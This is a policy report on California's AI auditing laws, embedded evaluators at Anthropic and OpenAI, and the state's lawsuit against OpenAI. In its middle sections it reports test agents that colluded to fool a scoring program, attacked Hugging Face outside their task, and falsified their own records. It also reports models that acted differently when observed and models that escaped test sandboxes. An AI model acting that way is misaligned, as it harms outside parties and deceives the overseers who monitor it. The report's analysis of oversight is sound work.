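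The state evaluates independent verification organizations (IVOs) but doesn't set a level of safety that models must reach. It will convene working groups to help identify standards, and the groups must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to include its findings about any developer.

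An IVO may take payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This matches the flat fee in the Gujarat trial but leaves out the trial's other reforms, since the developer still chooses the auditor and nobody has to repeat the auditor's tests. In the auditor's inequality, designation raises *F*, the penalty for a false report, because an IVO could lose a valuable status. It does little to lower *L*, the business an auditor loses by reporting honestly, or to raise *b*, the chance of a back-check.

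Rif Saurous of the non-profit evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This admission goes against METR's own interest, which makes it more credible than an auditor's denial of such pressure would be.

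### What a developer gets in return

A developer with no duty to be audited needs some other reason to pay for an audit. Successive drafts of SB 813 offered developers less and less incentive. Under an early version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

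The next version dropped that presumption and created a state commission to designate IVOs. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the commission was to publish minimum standards based on legal requirements and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond them, both by mid-2026. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes private governance of AI, sponsored the bill. The final law has no commission and gives the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency.

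A single sentence replaced the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of the standards the state has identified is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm writes in a guide on Mondaq that the exact meaning is unclear, but that the wording suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The benefit is limited because it doesn't exist until the state has identified a standard. It also rests on an audit having taken place, and the sentence doesn't cover whether the developer passed or fixed what the auditor found. If an auditor warned of a flaw and the developer released the model anyway, the person suing would want to show the jury that report, so an audit could hurt the developer who paid for it.

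Suppose a developer estimates a 10 per cent chance of being sued for $200 million and a 50 per cent chance of losing if sued, for an expected loss of $10 million. If the old presumption cut its chance of losing to 20 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $4 million, and a thorough audit costing $3 million would pay for itself. If the new clause cuts it only to 45 per cent, the saving is $1 million, less than the thorough audit costs. A superficial audit at $300,000 would still be worthwhile if the court gave it equal weight. These figures are invented, but they show that the incentive to buy a thorough audit depends heavily on judges distinguishing good audits from bad ones.

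Dropping the presumption was still reasonable. An injured person, who rarely has access to a developer's internal records, would have struggled to prove carelessness. In 2025, nobody could be sure that a certificate meant much. Customers, investors and insurers may come to value an IVO's report more than the courts do, but for now the state gives a developer only a weak reason to seek one.

### The order of 18 September

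Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which brought forward two of the deadlines. He cited apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Publish requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
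| Open the register of auditors, with fees and a way to report misconduct | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered covered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

Auditors will therefore have 13 months when they can register but don't have to. There is no deadline for designating the first IVO, and an IVO's first annual report comes at least a year after its designation, so the legislature is unlikely to see one before the middle of 2028. Newsom leaves office before either of the new deadlines. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order, which would restore the dates in the law.

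The order also told the agency to study four stronger measures. These would require large frontier developers to place IVOs inside their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations, have their published safety documents independently verified, build a "kill switch" that an IVO would test repeatedly, and report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model. A few outside evaluators already work inside the companies by agreement, but the order itself did not require this.

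The agency's recommendations, which the state released on 18 November, go well beyond the September laws. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. They would have to give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers itself, which would address the pressure Saurous described.

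A proposed surcharge on audit fees might work against the other proposals. The state would add it to what developers pay auditors, to fund a planned public computing service called CalCompute. At 10 per cent, the surcharge would add $300,000 to a $3 million audit but only $30,000 to a $300,000 one. A developer free to choose would have another reason to buy the cheaper audit, unless the state also set a minimum standard of work.

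None of this is law. Newsom announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December, which would leave them just over two weeks to pass it. Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but he does not mention auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes.

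### Letting private regulators compete

The idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the November recommendations. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and can't revise them fast enough. They propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

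Letting developers choose their regulator is meant to produce better regulation. If one private regulator finds a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour, developers will prefer that regulator, and its rivals will have to improve. The government has the more manageable task of checking whether each regulator's clients achieve the required outcomes.

But developers may prefer a regulator for being lenient. Suppose a private regulator makes $1 million a year from each developer it oversees. If it relaxes its tests and wins three clients from a rival, it gains $3 million a year. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government oversee the regulators and revoke the licence of any that fails. If the licence is worth $40 million in future profits, leniency becomes unprofitable on average once the yearly chance of losing the licence exceeds 7.5 per cent.

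That threat is weaker under SB 813, because an auditor that loses its designation can continue as an ordinary registered auditor. If the designation is worth only $5 million, the chance of losing it has to exceed 60 per cent to deter the auditor. A shortage of auditors would weaken even the threat of revoking a compulsory licence. If ten developers relied on three licensed regulators that could each assess four, revoking one licence would leave two developers with nobody to assess them, so officials would hesitate to do it.

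How the government rewards private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses an evolutionary model in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. Rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies worked badly, because companies adjusted their behaviour to how hard regulators were looking, which left regulators little reason to invest in better methods. It worked better to reward regulators routinely and withhold the reward from any that missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. This result rests on a model's assumptions, not evidence from a real market, but the reasoning fits the Gujarat trial, where auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

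Such a rule depends on someone discovering what a regulator missed. SB 53's incident reports could help, since the state could ask whether an IVO had assessed the system involved and, if so, why the IVO had not foreseen the failure. But for the worst risks, these reports come too late. State law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the possibility of a single event that kills more than 50 people, and a licensing system should be able to identify careless auditors before such an event happens.

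SB 813 includes only part of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. The state selects the assessors and can end their designations, but it sets no outcome for developers to achieve and doesn't require them to buy the assessors' services. The November recommendations would add both. But if the state also assigned the auditors, developers could no longer choose among them, and the competition that was supposed to improve regulation would mostly disappear. Giving up that competition may be worthwhile because there are so few frontier developers. A state agency could still compare the auditors' methods and give more work to the better ones.

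### Auditors first or audits first

Illinois has gone further than California in creating demand for audits. Its SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. California has in effect started with rules for the auditors instead, and there are reasonable arguments for both approaches.

The argument for qualifying auditors before requiring audits is that a mandate creates demand for audits even if no one is able to do them. Under New York's law, auditors whom nobody had approved produced audits of uneven quality. Ziosi and her co-authors describe a related dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. They add that California's first decisions will shape how it manages these risks for years. An early mandate could entrench whatever tests exist in its first year, along with the firms that sell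 them. SB 53 lets the state collect evidence in the meantime.

The argument for mandating audits before qualifying auditors is that auditors won't pay to develop tests unless they expect clients. California offers them a register, a possible designation and a handful of potential customers, all of whom can decline. It is also hard to design good criteria before auditors have done many audits. And a mandate may never follow, because qualifying auditors doesn't stop opponents from defeating it. Opponents have already defeated one mandate, when legislators removed the 2030 audits from SB 53.

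Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie report now have a stake in this choice. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has since moved to OpenAI. The report's case for flexibility suits frontier developers, but the stronger outside assessment it calls for would cost them money.

The two arguments conflict only if a mandate has to start at once. A legislature can pass one now and set a later date for the first audit, which gives auditors a reason to invest and the state time to decide who qualifies. Illinois and California may achieve something like this by accident. California's criteria for IVOs are due in May 2027 and its register in December 2027, just before the Illinois audits begin. A developer operating in both states could hire a Californian IVO for its Illinois audit if the IVO met Illinois's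 own conditions. Demand may also spread further. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

Newsom's draft bill could do the same within California if its audit requirement began some time after May 2027. If the requirement took effect in January, developers would have to hire licensed auditors before the state had published the criteria for choosing them.

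## Outside evaluators inside the companies after the Hugging Face attack

California's ban on unregistered audits doesn't begin until 2029, but by the autumn of 2026 a few outsiders were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These embedded evaluators have continuing access to a developer's internal models, records and staff. The two companies promised this access after OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and have granted it on very different terms.

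### The attack and two explanations of it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, found a way to exchange messages, and organised joint projects to fool the scoring program. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

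OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Preventing a repeat depends on knowing which explanation is right, because protecting the answers better would do little to stop agents that are studying the scoring program.

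### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outsiders could learn on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for the non-profit evaluator METR, and Greenblatt came on contract from the research group Redwood. The three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover.

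| Inside the inquiry | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and with what instructions | How the behaviour arose in training |
| The order of the main events | Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked |
| How the agents collaborated | How far the security breach extended |
| What reasoning they wrote down | OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes |
| Whether they hid what they did | A later breach of OpenAI's own systems |

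The first exclusion is the most serious. The day before the first visit, METR had published a call for independent investigators to examine such incidents, including how the agents' motives arose from training.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, the full records of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out in a draft report that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators had no right to demand any of this, but the prospect of a published report listing the missing evidence probably helped persuade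 OpenAI to supply it.

They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The test is a little like a back-check in Gujarat, except that both sets of records came from OpenAI.

About 1,200 agents had used the shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. Many also researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small false entries.

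The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't rule out that agents had altered some records without leaving a trace. Their biggest difficulty was the volume of text, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These assistants produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the humans missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

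### What the free credits imply

METR took no fee for the investigation, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation accepts no payment for such work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and model use.

The credits are unlikely to have bought a favourable report. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The credits were worth less than 0.6 per cent of that, so METR could have paid for them itself.

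METR couldn't have bought the other things OpenAI supplied, which included the transcripts, conversations with staff, a tenfold increase in how fast it could run the model, and a version of the model without the filters that had blocked some of the analysis. OpenAI could refuse all of these next time. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR had no fee to lose, but the *L* in the auditor's inequality, which is what an auditor loses by reporting honestly, also includes access, both at the company it has just criticised and at other companies that see the criticism.

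The credits also limited the analysis to OpenAI's own model. A rival's model might have assessed the transcripts more critically, but OpenAI presumably would not have let METR send them to a competitor.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private report had more than 100. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

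Outside evaluators had less freedom in another review that summer, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new flaws and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. If the fixes work, this review is a clearer example of outside access making a developer safer than the more famous report on the attack is.

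### From a promise to a contract

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers embed outside evaluators to make a slowdown in AI development verifiable. The journalist Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered evaluators the right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the game between Alder and Birch, such evaluators could give each developer more reason to believe that the other was keeping its safety programme.

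In private, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of 5 October, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make the evaluator more dependent on one developer and less able to compare developers. The companies' fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, though the key only gave access to public models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its talks, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators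 it had not worked with before.

RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that over 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position in at least some of the talks, and later that month it announced three tiers of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms.

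| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly dispute the redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's evaluators are not allowed to own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

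UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its inspectors, Anthropic chose METR. METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report in October and November. It had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so these reviews alone don't show what the new access added.

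### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for six people over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details |
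| **METR** | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records | Unclear |
| **Transluce** | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
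| **Goodfire** | Study models' inner workings during training to find and fix problems | Internal models and systems | General findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI is not allowed to remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI said in October that its standard practice is to redact confidential information before publication and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

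The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive part of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal chat. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a safety warning, and the only record was in that chat, Apollo couldn't report the warning if OpenAI declined to confirm the story. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

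Employees may also be afraid to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The three had been closely involved with METR's investigation and regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

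Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than evaluation. A firm that helps debug a model's training has a stake in the result, and California's new rules would probably stop it from later auditing controls it had helped build. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. To its credit, Goodfire turned the idea down, but most auditors would find it hard to ignore an offer of that size from a client.

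ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo's examination of monitoring fits fairly well with the accord's call for an outside check on controls. But thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The follow-up planned with Transluce for early 2027 would come closer to such a check, because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

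Google and Meta have also let outsiders examine unreleased models. In early 2026 they took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot in which METR tested internal models and reviewed private evidence about the risks from AI agents. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over its report. But any of them could withdraw partway through for any reason, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so a developer could have left as soon as the results began to look bad. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a separate assessment of Meta's Muse Spark in May. Neither exercise gave evaluators the continuing access that METR now has at Anthropic.

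### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, offers a way to compare these arrangements. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information, so testing a finished model through the same interface that customers use does not count as an audit.

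The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly covers particular systems | Best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Has more private information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
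| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust, and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to models' inner workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

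The paper appeared ten months before OpenAI's agreements, so placing them on its scale requires interpretation. Apollo's agreement seems to belong between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo can see training records and monitoring systems that few outsiders have seen, but it still has to rely on OpenAI's choice of employees and on the company's formal confirmations. METR's and Transluce's agreements fit AAL-1 better because each covers a small part of the company's work, although METR can examine its part in depth. Goodfire's agreement hardly fits the scale because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve models.

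Together, the four agreements fall short of AAL-2 because nobody examines how the company makes decisions about safety. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest because it combines broad access with the right to publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices.

### Letting the company choose

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the evaluators examine, or set different terms for each of them. A developer's control over scope can mislead the public even when the evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer has completed five training runs, one of which produced a dangerous model. An evaluator that examines one run chosen at random has a 20 per cent chance of examining the dangerous one. If the developer suspects which run that is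 and makes the choice itself, the chance can fall to zero, and the evaluator will truthfully report finding nothing. OpenAI's choice of its largest run for METR looks better than that, because new kinds of misbehaviour could well appear there first.

But for now, only the developers can grant this access. No American regulator can order a developer to open its training records to an evaluator, so an evaluator that rejected OpenAI's terms would see nothing. In their work in July and August, METR's investigators accepted a narrow scope and still corrected the first public explanation of the attack.

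This is a good reason for an evaluator to accept limited access, but it doesn't explain why the company should also choose the evaluator. OpenAI could open the same records to a group that someone else had picked, and keep a right to object on security grounds. With so few qualified groups, though, that would probably achieve less than random assignment could in Gujarat. For now, better terms may matter more than changing who picks the evaluator. Anthropic's example suggests that developers can accept such terms, since the company gave up a veto over METR's reports within weeks of seeking strict control over what evaluators published. OpenAI has the same kinds of secrets to protect, so it would struggle to argue that Anthropic's terms are impossible.

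### When the evaluator causes the accident

Giving evaluators more independence would not make all of them careful. The testing firm Irregular ran exercises in which OpenAI's models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but mistakenly gave them access when it set up the test environment. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Irregular found no harm beyond that site's own data, though its review was unfinished when OpenAI published its account in August.

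OpenAI attributes the accident to the configuration of Irregular's environment. ITPro likewise named Irregular in a headline as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, Irregular reported the problem itself, paused the tests, notified those affected and added safeguards. It also began writing a paper on how to run such tests safely. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside evaluators agree on isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. This response is sensible and suggests that OpenAI had left too much to Irregular.

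The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, had similar trouble in the same month. It gave models internet access during a hacking exercise so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It later found 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute said that it had not told the models what they could and couldn't do online, and that this may have contributed. It spotted the activity three days after the exercise began and contained it within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until six days later.

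An evaluator therefore needs rules for running its tests as well as freedom to report the results. California's register probably won't cover a firm that only tests what models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could set containment rules for every evaluator, so that safety would not depend on each client's contract.

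### Whether the methods can keep up

Some specialists doubt that even well-run evaluators with generous access could do what Amodei wants. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. METR has six people at Anthropic, but Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the system.

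Evaluators who share an office and go for drinks with a developer's employees may find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An evaluation organisation could reduce this risk by rotating its staff, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

Models may also change their behaviour when they are watched. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. The effect was small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models no longer show this recognition and that the field doesn't really know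 how to solve the problem. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Steinhardt replied that random sampling doesn't help researchers anticipate new problems.

In METR's investigation, three experts could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they relied on a model they didn't fully trust. More time would have helped, but a larger incident could produce ten times as many records. Better AI assistants would also help, provided evaluators could check them without depending on the company under review.

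*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. It proposes that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and expire when they are no longer met, with automated monitoring between deeper reviews. Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so such monitoring would need a much longer commitment than OpenAI has made to either.

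## California's suit against OpenAI and the enforcement of safety promises

Embedded evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them, but a court can order a company to hand over its records. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other times it lost control of its agents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the suit the first by a state over these cyberattacks. Much of the case depends on what OpenAI had told the public about its safety work.

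### How a promise acquires legal force

American consumer law rarely requires a software company to test its products in a particular way, but it forbids misleading the public about them. Suppose an AI developer called Birch announces that its staff review every alert from the system that monitors its AI agents, but they review only one in fifty. The state can sue even though Birch had no duty to review any alerts, because customers may have relied on the false claim when they chose Birch. Birch could comply by reviewing every alert or by correcting the announcement.

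California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state has to show that a claim was likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't need to find a customer who believed the claim and lost money. As under the False Claims Act, a vague claim such as "our controls are robust" is hard to prove false.

Promises about the future are harder to enforce than claims about the present. A company that honestly meant to keep a pledge and later dropped it in public, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, has not necessarily deceived anyone. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a private plaintiff in Hawaii says he wants a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company adopts safety measures it once announced. These include giving 20 per cent of its resources to alignment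 and safety research, a commitment it has since abandoned. He is asking for more than deception law normally provides, since a company can usually cure a false claim by withdrawing it.

A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and a factory that pollutes a river can commit one even if it never claimed to be clean. If Birch's agents kept breaking into hospital computers, Birch could not defend itself by arguing that it had said nothing about monitoring. The state would have to show that the harm was widespread and serious enough to outweigh the value of what Birch was doing.

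Deception law therefore holds a company to the methods it says it uses, while nuisance law holds it responsible for results. In September 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, which they could obstruct. In The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025), Bonta left it to OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safer and said, "We're interested in the outcome." OpenAI announced parental controls the same week. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) disputed OpenAI's web page on those controls with the words "Not so," so a measure announced while two states were pressing OpenAI became part of a third state's lawsuit.

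### The complaint of 16 November

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common way to leave room to add others. The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and under section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a nuisance.

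The deception claim rests on a contrast between OpenAI's assurances and its conduct. No court has yet tested the state's account of either.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges happened |
|---|---|
| It ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
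| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| It tested models in sandboxes (isolated environments) strong enough to prevent real damage | It kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models |

The delay in the second row comes from OpenAI's own account of when it found out, so the state should have little trouble proving it. Proving that the delay made the earlier assurance false is harder, because OpenAI could argue that even a good monitoring system can miss something new. A more specific promise would help the state, and Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to build the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules for dangerous capabilities, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026),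 an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

The state also objects that OpenAI removes protections from its models while it experiments on them. This allegation is weaker than it sounds, because government testers use models without these protections too. The danger comes from running such a model in an environment it can escape, and a court order that banned the practice outright would also stop useful tests.

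The unfair competition claim also covers conduct that involved no promise. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. That part of the claim and the nuisance claim could survive even if a judge decided that OpenAI's assurances were too vague to mislead anyone.

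OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is the most quoted number in the case. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and his office referring to "at least 80 cyber incidents". But IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that stole passwords might both count as losses of control.

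Bonta says he can't tell how serious the cases were because OpenAI won't give him the details. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers, is not one of the two laws named at the head of the complaint, even though a single violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. This may be because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have caused either. A separate category does cover some models that deceive their developers. The state could in principle still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unlawful" practices, which can include violations of other statutes.

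### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he described "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack that included technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI also says it notified the affected organisations.

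OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The state points to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. If OpenAI knew about that break-in when it happened, it had a warning a month before the larger attack. If it found out only afterwards, the break-in suggests weak monitoring more than a willingness to ignore evidence.

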